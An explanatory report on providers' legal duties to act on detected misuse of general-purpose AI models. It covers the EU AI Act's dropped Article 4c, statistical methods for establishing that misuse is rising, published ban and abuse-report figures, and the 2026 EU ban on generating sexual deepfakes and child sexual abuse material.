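# What general-purpose AI providers must do once they detect a pattern of misuse

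## The duty to act on known misuse and where it came from

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Large language models, which write text and computer code on request, are a familiar example. The company or group that develops such a model and makes it available is its provider. Some people use these models for fraud, harassment or other purposes that the law or the provider forbids, and a provider can often tell that such use is growing before it can tell who is behind it. This report covers what the provider must do at that point.

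The European Union came close to a general rule in 2022, when the governments negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, considered an Article 4c that would have obliged providers to act on "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The phrase stayed in the draft for a little over four months, and the article was removed before the Act became law in 2024. The closest EU rule now in force has applied only since 2 December 2026. It is part of the prohibitions on AI systems generating sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material that the Council of the EU (2026) listed in April.

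Misuse ordinarily means use that breaks the law or the provider's stated rules. A misuse trend is a change in the rate of misuse across many users, or a persistent level of it, that the provider knows about from aggregate evidence. Suppose an automated filter flags 2 in every 10,000 conversations as attempted fraud in March and 6 in June. The provider knows that the rate of flags has tripled across its users as a whole, but not whether one gang with many accounts or a thousand unconnected people caused the rise. Some of the flags will also be false positives, which are lawful requests that the filter wrongly marked. Liability law treats knowing the rate of misuse differently from knowing who is responsible.

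### Who can see misuse and who can stop it

What a provider can do about misuse depends largely on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers the provider controls, and users reach it through an app or an API (a programming interface through which other software sends requests), so the provider can cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model themselves, and nobody can recall the copies.

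Other companies usually stand between the provider and the person using the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the provider of the model, the fine-tuner who trains it further for a narrower purpose, the integrator who builds it into an application, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the application in its work. A large technology company may hold several of these roles. Open-weight models often also have a third-party host, a separate company that stores the model for download or runs it for customers.

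| Actor | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Requests, answers and accounts on its own service; behind an outside app, often only the app builder's account | Single requests, accounts, an app builder's access, the model itself |
| Provider of an open-weight model | Download figures, outside reports, public examples of misuse | Its own further distribution and later versions, but not existing copies |
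| Third-party host | Downloads from its site, or requests to the copies it runs | Its own hosting of the model and its own customers' access |
| App builder | Its users and the purpose of its app | Features and users of that app |
| User | The actual use and often its effects | That use |

The party best able to detect a pattern of misuse is therefore often less able than others to identify the people involved. A hosted provider may see the same scam script arrive through thirty different apps, which no single app builder could notice, but not have the names of the people who typed it.

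Teichmann argues that legal duties should follow control, along with foreseeability, benefit and capability. On this view, a provider that publishes its weights gives up direct control over later use, and part of the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. That works tolerably well when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can find and fine, but it works badly for misuse, because the deployer may be the one committing the fraud.

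### Draft Article 4c

General-purpose models were not part of the Act's initial draft, according to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly by their use, with the heaviest requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate and the country holding the six-month presidency drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an Article 52a under which supplying a general-purpose system did not by itself bring anyone under the Act. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would count as its provider.

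France reversed this. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes how the French text dropped the Slovenian language and brought in general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The phrase about trends makes its first appearance there, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May 2022. Its Article 4b imposed a selection of the high-risk requirements on these systems, among them risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after release. Article 4c then offered a way out, in three paragraphs:

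1. Article 4b would not apply if the provider explicitly excluded any high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system.
2. The provider had to make that exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system.
3. A provider that detected, or heard from others about, "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to take "all necessary measures" to prevent more of it.

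The exemption needed a safeguard of this kind. Commenting on the next version of the text, the German government (2022) warned that providers could easily circumvent Article 4b by writing "Not intended for high-risk uses" or similar in their terms and conditions, and asked whether the Presidency saw the same risk. Article 4c(1) in effect invited that disclaimer. Under the second and third paragraphs, however, a provider could not use the disclaimer if it expected people to ignore it, and had to act once they did.

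The third paragraph was unchanged in substance in the July text that the Council of the EU (2022) circulated for written comments by 2 September. It still included the phrase "all necessary measures" and still did not mention proportionality. Italy and Germany both commented on that text in detail, but neither addressed Article 4c.

On 23 September 2022, the Czech Presidency deleted "statistically significant trends" in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), explaining that it had replaced the reference with "a clearer formulation". A provider that detected market misuse or was informed of it would now have to take "all necessary and proportionate measures", with particular regard to the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks. The Presidency also tightened the exemption in the first paragraph by requiring the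 provider to exclude "all" high-risk uses instead of "any". Under the earlier wording, a provider might have argued that excluding one such use was enough.

The Presidency's only stated reason for the change was clarity, and the French wording was unclear. It set no baseline, period, significance level or population of users for identifying a trend. But the edit also changed the duty itself. Under the French wording, a provider could receive forty credible complaints and have no duty to act until they amounted to a trend, after which it had to take every necessary measure, with no express limit. Under the Czech wording, a single detected case triggered the duty, though closing one account might then be enough. The scale of misuse now helped determine how much the provider had to do, rather than whether it had to act. The Czech wording was also imprecise, since "proportionate" leaves plenty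 to argue about, but European courts and regulators apply that standard all the time. They have far less practice in deciding whether a company's misuse figures are statistically significant.

In October, Belgium asked for changes to Articles 4a and 4b but not to 4c, according to the Council of the EU's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (2022). The general approach, the Council's agreed position for negotiating with the European Parliament, kept the Czech wording of Article 4c, without the phrase about statistical trends. Its text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November and sent to ministers on 6 December.

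### What "market misuse" meant, and whom the duty bound

Article 4c was aimed mainly at high-risk uses that the provider had excluded, rather than at criminal use. The general approach does not define "market misuse". The nearest term it defines, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", concerns use that departs from a system's intended purpose. That test is hard to apply to a system that can do almost anything, and the July text even provided that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, though the December version dropped that sentence. This left the provider's own exclusion of high-risk uses, in the article's first paragraph, as the standard for judging misuse.

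The German government's comments gave the example of an employer that runs applicants' photographs through a general image-recognition system. If the provider had excluded high-risk uses, this would be market misuse even though the employer might have no criminal intent. A swindler who uses a language model to write phishing emails commits a crime, but drafting emails is not a high-risk use under the Act, and on the narrow reading Article 4c would not have covered it. A broader reading is possible because the drafters left the term open. Even so, the 2022 draft is a weak precedent for a duty to fight AI-enabled crime.

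The duty's position also makes it unclear whom it bound. It was in the third paragraph of Article 4c, which was titled "Exceptions to Article 4b". Article 4a provided that general-purpose systems "shall only comply" with Article 4b and a few other named provisions, which did not include Article 4c. Read literally, then, the third paragraph did not clearly bind anyone. It makes more sense to read it as a condition of the exemption, so that a provider exempt from Article 4b because it had excluded high-risk uses had to enforce that exclusion. This fits the rest of the scheme, since providers under Article 4b already had to monitor their systems after release and exempt providers did not. Yet the paragraph refers only to "the provider", and a regulator could have argued that it bound every provider of a general-purpose system, exempt or not.

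If acting on known misuse was a condition of the exemption, the draft could also have discouraged exempt providers from looking for misuse. They had no duty to look, only to act on what they detected or heard about. A provider that looked and found misuse would then have reason to think people might misuse its system, and could lose the exemption under the second paragraph. The drafters left open whether prompt action under the third paragraph would preserve it.

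The draft clearly covered providers that published their models' weights, because its definition of a general-purpose system covered systems "including as open source software". A company whose model was already on thousands of private computers would have had the same obligation to prevent further misuse as one that could close accounts.

### How the 2023 negotiations replaced the scheme

Opposition centred on the larger structure of Articles 4a to 4c. In the U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an informal position paper, American officials objected that suppliers of general-purpose AI "may have limited visibility" of later use and of the context in which others deploy the system. They called the risk-management obligations very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet. This objection is strong for open-weight models and for systems embedded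 deep in other companies' products. It is weaker for a hosted model, whose provider processes every request, and it hardly applies to Article 4c(3), which took effect only once the provider knew of the misuse. The officials also wanted Article 4c removed to the extent that it forced companies to disclose trade secrets, which none of its three paragraphs did.

In June 2023 (Digital Watch, *EU AI Act*, 2023), the European Parliament adopted amendments that took a different approach. Article 28b placed requirements directly on "foundation models", roughly equivalent to general-purpose models, before anyone built them into a system. That September, Microsoft (2023) urged negotiators to delete Articles 4a, 4b and 4c and keep the Parliament's concept.

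By 28 November the Council's Presidency, then held by Spain, was proposing to merge the two positions. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of that date set out limited duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable. It proposed two numerical thresholds for that category: more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, or at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise. The next version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December, lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 and dropped the one based on business users.

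Under that compromise, every provider had to document its model, including its acceptable use policy, though providers of models with freely licensed, public weights were exempt from most of the general duties unless the models carried systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the model's use, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The explanatory recitals describe misuse as a factor that influences systemic risk, but no article required the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model to act when it learned of misuse.

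The Presidency's November note explained the merger without mentioning Article 4c. Negotiators probably dropped Article 4c because it was an exception to Article 4b, which they had already given up. This also removed the duty to act on known misuse, although apparently no one had argued against the duty itself. The Act adopted in June 2024 has no Article 4c.

### Four parts of a duty to act

Any duty to act on known misuse has a trigger, a required measure, a standard of proportionality and someone who checks compliance. Lawmakers can be strict about one of these and lax about another.

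The trigger is the knowledge or event that brings the duty into force, such as one credible report, a statistical trend or a serious incident. The trigger in Article 4c changed from a trend to any detected or reported misuse. Neither version required an exempt provider to monitor for misuse, so a company could avoid the trigger by remaining unaware of it.

A measure is the corrective step that the provider must then take. Article 4c required that it aim to prevent further misuse, but didn't specify how. The provider of a hosted model could block requests or suspend accounts, for example, but preventing further misuse of an open-weight model would be much harder and perhaps impossible.

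A proportionate measure fits the scale and seriousness of the misuse and burdens lawful users no more than necessary. The two factors that the Czech Presidency wrote into Article 4c both concern the misuse. Lawful users, who are worse off when a provider tightens its filters or withdraws a feature, had to rely on the general words "necessary and proportionate" for protection.

Article 4c was least detailed on oversight. It did not require the provider to notify anyone, keep a record of what it had found or justify its response. The general approach allowed anyone who suspected an infringement of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products. But to judge whether a response suited the scale of the misuse, that authority would have needed figures that in most cases only the provider would have had.

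## How to establish that misuse is rising

Misuse of a widely used model is rare compared with lawful use, so even a very accurate detector flags mostly lawful users. A slight change to the detector can then look like a large change in users' behavior. A provider trying to show that misuse has risen, or a regulator checking its figures, therefore has to do more than count flags. The work has six steps: define the category of misuse, collect signals, estimate the rate, test whether it has changed, rule out other explanations and record the decision.

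### Defining the category

"Fraud" is too loose a category to count. A request to write a convincing bank email about a locked account may come from a swindler, or from someone who runs phishing drills at an insurance company. A usable definition settles such cases in advance, so that two reviewers of the same conversation usually agree, though not always. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Users' intentions are probably harder to judge from text than ChatGPT's replies are.

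The definition also needs a unit, such as accounts or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures concern distress rather than misuse, but fraud would raise the same difficulty, because a swindler who sends a thousand requests from one account adds one to a count of accounts and a thousand to a count of messages.

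A provider also has to choose the baseline, the period and the population of users before it looks at the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever comparison shows or hides a rise. The French draft of Article 4c left all three choices open.

### Collecting signals

For a hosted model, the main signal usually comes from an automated classifier, a program that scans requests and responses and flags those that look like misuse. It applies the same rule to all the traffic it covers, which makes it the best basis for calculating a rate of misuse. But it mostly finds the kinds of misuse its designers anticipated.

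Privacy-preserving summaries of usage can fill part of that gap. Software sorts large numbers of conversations into groups by topic and gives staff a description of each group, without names or the conversations themselves. A new kind of scam may appear as a group nobody expected. The method is poor at finding rare misuse because it leaves out groups that contain only a few people, to protect their privacy.

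User reports, outside researchers and the police mostly supply individual cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. The company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also describes combining proactive detection with user reports. Outside reports tend to arrive late. Someone who loses money to a scam email rarely knows that a model wrote it, let alone which one, and is more likely to complain to a bank or the police than to the provider.

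The number of reports also depends on how earlier reports were handled. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates supervisors who cannot investigate every report they receive. Each month brings an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and 5 from experts. Supervisors who took the highest-priority reports first did better at reducing serious risks, but they could neglect problems raised by ordinary users and so discourage those users from reporting. The reporting rates and the effect of neglect on later reporting were assumptions, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in practice. Still, a provider whose user reports are falling should check whether it has been responding to them.

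Outside data sets also have selection problems. Cebrian and colleagues tested their model on WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, more than 150,000 of which (about 15%) contain toxic content. This share is weak evidence about misuse by ChatGPT's users in general, because the people in WildChat had agreed to have their conversations recorded in return for free access, and toxic content is not the same as misuse.

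### Estimating the rate

A hypothetical service has 10 million weekly active accounts, of which 1,000 misuse the model. Its classifier catches 90% of the misusers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 900 misusers and 9,999 other accounts, so about 8% of its 10,899 flags are correct.

The classifier is right about 99.9% of lawful accounts, but the result is still poor because misuse is so rare. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as misuse in this example. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A provider could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging accounts, but it would then miss more of the misuse.

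The provider can still estimate the true rate if it knows how often the classifier errs. The flags consist of the misusers it catches and the lawful users it wrongly marks:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease surveys for errors in the test. Here the flag rate is 0.10899%, so the estimate is (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, or 1,000 accounts.

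The formula is accurate only if the error rates put into it are accurate. When misuse is rare, the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny mistake in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the provider took that rate to be 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give an estimate of about minus 112 misusers.

### Testing for a change

Suppose the number of misusers doubles to 2,000. The classifier catches 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 9,998 lawful accounts, which makes 11,798 flags in total. Flags have risen by 899, or about 8%, although the number of misusers has doubled.

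To judge whether chance could explain the rise, a simple test treats each weekly count as Poisson, the distribution for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is roughly its square root. For the difference between two such counts, it is the square root of their sum:

√(10,899 + 11,798) ≈ 151

A rise of 899 is about six standard deviations. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur about twice in a billion comparisons. But only 15% of the flagged accounts now belong to misusers. The provider can be almost certain that something has changed but has little reason to suspect any particular account, which limits how it can respond.

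Flags often come in clusters, so their counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. One gang may run fifty accounts, and one popular prompt may set off the classifier thousands of times. A provider should therefore measure how much its counts normally vary from week to week. If the standard deviation is twice the Poisson prediction, the same rise amounts to three standard deviations instead of six. Running many tests also increases the number of false alarms. A provider that checks 20 categories every week makes 1,040 comparisons a year, and at the conventional 5% significance level it should expect about 52 false alarms even if misuse never changes.

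For rare and very serious misuse, the test is nearly useless. If 10 accounts out of the 10 million were seeking help with a biological weapon and the number doubled, the same classifier would produce 9 more flags on top of about 10,000, while ordinary variation in the difference is around 140. A duty that began only with a statistically significant trend would never apply to such a case, however alarming the conversations were. In such cases, one confirmed account should be enough to prompt action.

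### Ruling out other explanations

The test shows that the number of flags has changed, but not why. Suppose that misuse stays at 1,000 accounts while the false-positive rate drifts from 0.1% to 0.109%, which is one more mistake for about every 11,000 lawful accounts. The classifier now wrongly flags 10,899 lawful accounts, and the total number of flags is almost exactly what it would have been if misuse had doubled and the false-positive rate had not changed.

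| | Misusers | Correct flags | False positives | All flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting week | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | 8.3% |
| Misuse doubles | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,998 | 11,798 | 15.3% |
| False-positive rate drifts | 1,000 | 900 | 10,899 | 11,799 | 7.6% |

The false-positive rate can drift even if the classifier stays the same. After a well-publicised hack, students and journalists may ask how it worked, and some of their questions will resemble an attacker's. If the provider kept using the old false-positive rate in the correction formula, it would wrongly conclude that misuse had doubled.

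To detect the drift in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.109% at two standard deviations, reviewers would have to check around a million randomly chosen lawful accounts in each week. Reviewing a random sample of the flagged accounts takes far less work. Out of 1,000 flagged accounts in the starting week, reviewers should find about 83 misusers. In the same size sample from the later week, they should find about 153 if misuse has doubled and about 76 if the classifier has drifted. The gap between 83 and 153 is nearly five standard deviations, so a modest team reviewing two days of flags could tell whether misuse has doubled or the classifier has drifted, which can't be determined from the full count of 11,798.

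This check shows that correct flags have doubled, but that would also happen if the classifier had become twice as good at catching misuse. A classifier that already caught 90% of misusers couldn't have improved that much, but one that caught 45% could have after an upgrade. Looking for missed cases among the unflagged accounts won't help much, since only about one in 100,000 is a misuser. A better method is to take misusers identified in some other way, such as through police inquiries, and see how many the classifier had already flagged. If it had flagged 36 out of 40, that would support the 90% figure, provided the cases known to police resemble the rest.

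Several other artefacts are easier to rule out. If the service grew by a little over 8% between the two weeks, flags would rise by about 899 with no change in the rate of misuse, so the provider has to divide flags by the number of active accounts. If engineers replaced the classifier or changed its threshold, they can run one version on both weeks' traffic. This removes the effect of that change, but not of lawful users asking different questions. If the provider broadened its definition of misuse, it should likewise apply one definition to both weeks.

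### Recording the decision

The record should let someone outside the company repeat the reasoning. It should include the definition, the periods compared, the number of active accounts, the classifier's version and error rates, the results of the review, the explanations staff considered and the name of the decision-maker. In the invented case, staff might record that flags rose by 8% and that reviewers found 83 misusers per 1,000 flagged accounts before the rise and 153 after it. After correcting for the 90% sensitivity, they would estimate between 800 and 1,200 misusers in the starting week and between 1,700 and 2,300 in the later one, allowing two standard deviations for sampling error.

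A provider should also record any decision not to act, with the reason and a review date. Otherwise, a year later, a provider that correctly dismissed a rise as classifier drift would look much the same as one that ignored it.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed published analysis of how misuse of a hosted model changes over time. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what the user of each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave 13,873 observations.

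The most common use was malware development, which the users of 560 of these 832 accounts (67.3%) had sought help with. Almost 65% had used Claude to disguise files or code, and 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network they had already broken into. The categories overlap, since the median account used 16 techniques. The 67.3% covers only these accounts, so it doesn't show how many Claude users write malware.

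Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Searching for accounts inside a compromised system also rose, by 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%. The researchers infer from this that attackers are increasingly using AI in the later stages of an attack.

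The change in risk scores is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half-year supplied about half of the accounts, the rise was between six and seven standard deviations. Selection is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that the 832 accounts were a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to assess their techniques. An account therefore entered the sample only if Anthropic noticed it, banned it and learned enough about it, and the probability of all three happening may have changed during the year.

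The share of sampled accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. It would have risen that much without any change in the people misusing Claude if these riskier accounts had become about two and a half times as likely as before, relative to low-risk accounts, to end up in the sample. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They cite the growth in later-stage techniques as further evidence of a real change, and it may be, but investigators who got better at spotting dangerous users would also have recorded more of those techniques.

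The sample cannot give a rate of misuse among all users, because it contains only users who had broken Anthropic's rules. It also cannot show whether the number of misusers rose. If 335 of 1,000 misusers were at medium risk or higher, and 403 of the low-risk ones then stopped, the share at medium risk or higher would rise from 33.5% to 56% even though the number of misusers had fallen by 40%. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, which may well be true, but these accounts are not evidence for it.

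The study is still useful for deciding what to look for. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the techniques associated with the highest scores, and a list of known cases is a reasonable basis for that update.

### What other published figures show

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans, for all reasons. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition covers the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition covers the first half of 2026. All three also count what the company sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States.

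| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have risen too, but Anthropic doesn't publish the number of active accounts alongside these figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate a ban rate from them. The stated grounds for a ban also grew from breaches of the Usage Policy alone in the first edition to include breaches of the terms of service and the supported regions policy in later ones. The later counts can therefore include people banned for using Claude from an unsupported country, who may not have harmed anyone.

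The error rate may have changed as well, since Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in each half of 2025 and almost 11% in the first half of 2026. That percentage can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because people who think a ban was unfair are more likely to appeal. But a jump of this size is a good reason to check for false positives before treating the number of bans as a measure of misuse.

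The NCMEC figures changed in both detection method and unit of counting. In early 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. By the next edition, it was also using classifiers. Anthropic says its classifier for previously unknown material accounted for 2,018 reports in the first half of 2026. By then, it was counting reports instead of pieces of content.

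The size of the increase in OpenAI's figures depends heavily on the unit counted. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content for the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces for the first half of 2025. Reports therefore rose 79-fold, while content rose 23-fold. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. None of these figures counts offenders, since OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one item.

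Threat reports, in which companies describe operations they have disrupted, are even less suited to measuring a trend. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 disrupted networks since February 2024, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts. These totals depend on how many investigators a company employs and which cases it chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones the company has found.

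Google and Microsoft study misuse by looking at attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's work for breached organisations and on activity involving its Gemini models, and reports that attackers are moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) finds that AI is shortening attacks and making sophisticated methods cheaper. These findings may show that AI-enabled attacks are becoming more dangerous, but neither company can tell from them what share of its own AI users is responsible.

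OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users in distress is the closest thing to a population rate. Providers could use the same method to publish rates for fraud or malware. Those rates would need the same caution, since OpenAI describes its figures as initial estimates that may change materially and warns that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

### What a provider cannot see

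Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their requests or the model's answers. The provider may still be able to screen that traffic as it passes through, but it can't apply a new classifier to last month's conversations or ask reviewers to check old flags. A rate based on retained data therefore describes only part of the service. If the mix of customers with and without retention changes, the measured rate can change even if nobody behaves differently.

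Harm can also be spread over many requests that each look harmless. In its work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI found that warning signs can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A classifier that examines each message separately will undercount such cases. Looking at whole accounts over longer periods helps, but the provider must then keep and analyse more data about people who have done nothing wrong, and it still sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who used more than one AI model, so a fall in misuse at one company may only mean that people have gone elsewhere.

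Open-weight models leave no traffic to measure, so the evidence has to come from outside signals such as police cases, victims' complaints, researchers' findings and modified versions offered for download. These can be enough to establish that serious misuse exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a finding that required no access to private computers. But outside signals can't establish the rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many people are running the model. Download figures don't show this, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and another may never be run.

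## What statutes require once misuse is known

Most of the statutory duties now in force begin when a provider sees misuse or receives a report of it, so the provider rarely has to prove that misuse is rising before it must act. Rates and error margins matter later, when a regulator asks whether the response worked. The duties are mostly narrow. Of the EU, China, the UK and the US, only China requires providers of public AI services to act against every kind of unlawful use.

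### The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material

The most precise of these duties is part of a ban in the European Union's AI Act. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", added two entries to the Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

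AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaigning organisation, supported the addition because existing EU law, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly governs how such images spread on platforms. The new entries cover the tools that make the images. These entries are narrower than their popular name, the ban on "nudification" apps, may suggest. Recital 12, in the Regulation's explanatory preamble, limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore generally doesn't cover a realistic picture of a politician in a bikini she never wore, even though such pictures were a large part of the Grok affair that prompted it.

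Article 5(1a) sets out when a provider may not supply a system that can produce the forbidden material. The capability alone does not make a system illegal. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision in full.

A provider may not place a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to produce this material. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph is banned however good its filters are. The only remedy is to stop supplying it. A service intended to depict real people with their consent can be lawful, but under recital 12, it should have reliable means of collecting and proving that consent.

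For a general image system, which has no such purpose, the ban applies only if three conditions hold together:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable.
2. Users can reproduce that output without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

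Correction is therefore part of what keeps the system lawful, not a separate obligation with its own deadline. On a literal reading, a provider with good filters but no working way to respond to reports meets the third condition for prohibition, and if the other two also hold, it is supplying a prohibited system.

The trigger resembles the Czech wording of Article 4c, which also applied once misuse was detected or reported, without requiring a trend. But a provider gains much less by not looking for misuse than it would have under the 2022 draft, because it must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse from the start. Recital 12 lists abuse detection and "notice and action mechanisms", through which people can report material and get a response, among the possible safeguards. A disclaimer would not help much either. Writing "not for intimate images" in the terms of service is evidence of the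 intended purpose, but it does not make the output less foreseeable.

Aggregate evidence can be enough to establish misuse. If a provider's own sampling shows that a filter lets through about 200 forbidden images a week, the provider has observed misuse and can repair the filter without knowing who made the images.

### How much correction is enough

Recital 12 requires safeguards to be reasonable for the particular system. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and either demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that the system will generate it. Installing the industry's usual filter is therefore not enough if the filter does not work. "Sufficiently reduce" is softer than the article's "reliably prevent", but a provider would be unwise to rely on it, because a recital helps courts interpret an article and cannot override it.

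Neither text sets a maximum failure rate. Suppose a provider fixes its filter after a report, and its testers then try the reported trick 300 times without success. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows that the trick now works less than 1% of the time. If users try it 10,000 times a day, up to 100 forbidden images a day could still get through. The Commission or the courts will have to decide whether that counts as reliable prevention.

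Testing whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material is itself a legal problem, because producing the material is normally a crime. Recital 13 allows for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's safeguards, but only where national law provides a defence. Before reproducing a reported failure, a provider must check that the country where its testers work has such a defence.

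### A hosted system and an open-weight system

Suppose a company runs a photo-editing service on its own servers. The service refuses requests to remove clothing, but a journalist reports that a roundabout phrasing gets past the refusal. Although producing such images is not the service's purpose, the output is reproducible because the same phrasing works repeatedly without technical modification. The company's position under the ban now depends on its safeguards, including its response to the report.

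Recital 12 suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a platform or a web interface, use "following and reporting methods for misuse cases" that comply with privacy and data protection law. This probably means tracing cases of misuse and having a way to report them. Safeguards "could include" these methods, so they are not compulsory in every case. But this company holds the requests, so it can search for the phrasing, count the accounts that used it, block it and check finished images before users see them. If the phrasing still works a month later, the company could hardly argue that its system has safeguards to correct reported misuse.

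Another company publishes an image model's weights with a filter that blocks nudity. A week later someone deletes the filter and posts the altered version online. The company cannot see or repair private copies. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable for the specific system, including its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The company could replace its own download with a repaired version and ask third-party hosts to remove the altered one. Nothing in the recital suggests that it must retrieve every copy.

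The allowance for open-source releases applies only to the duty to correct misuse, and the company still had to prevent the misuse as far as it reasonably could. If users can disable the filter by deleting one line of code, they need no significant technical modification to get the forbidden output, and the filter was probably never adequate. If they have to retrain the model on thousands of images, the company has a much better defence. A small add-on file that anyone can download and attach in a minute is harder to classify, because it takes skill to make but not to use.

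Someone who retrains a model for nudification and publishes the result may become the provider of a new system. That system's intended purpose would be to produce forbidden images, so its provider could not cite safeguards as a defense.

The ban in Article 5 may not cover an open-weight model released as a bare file of weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The release in the example probably counts as a system because it includes a small program. A free licence would not exempt it, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

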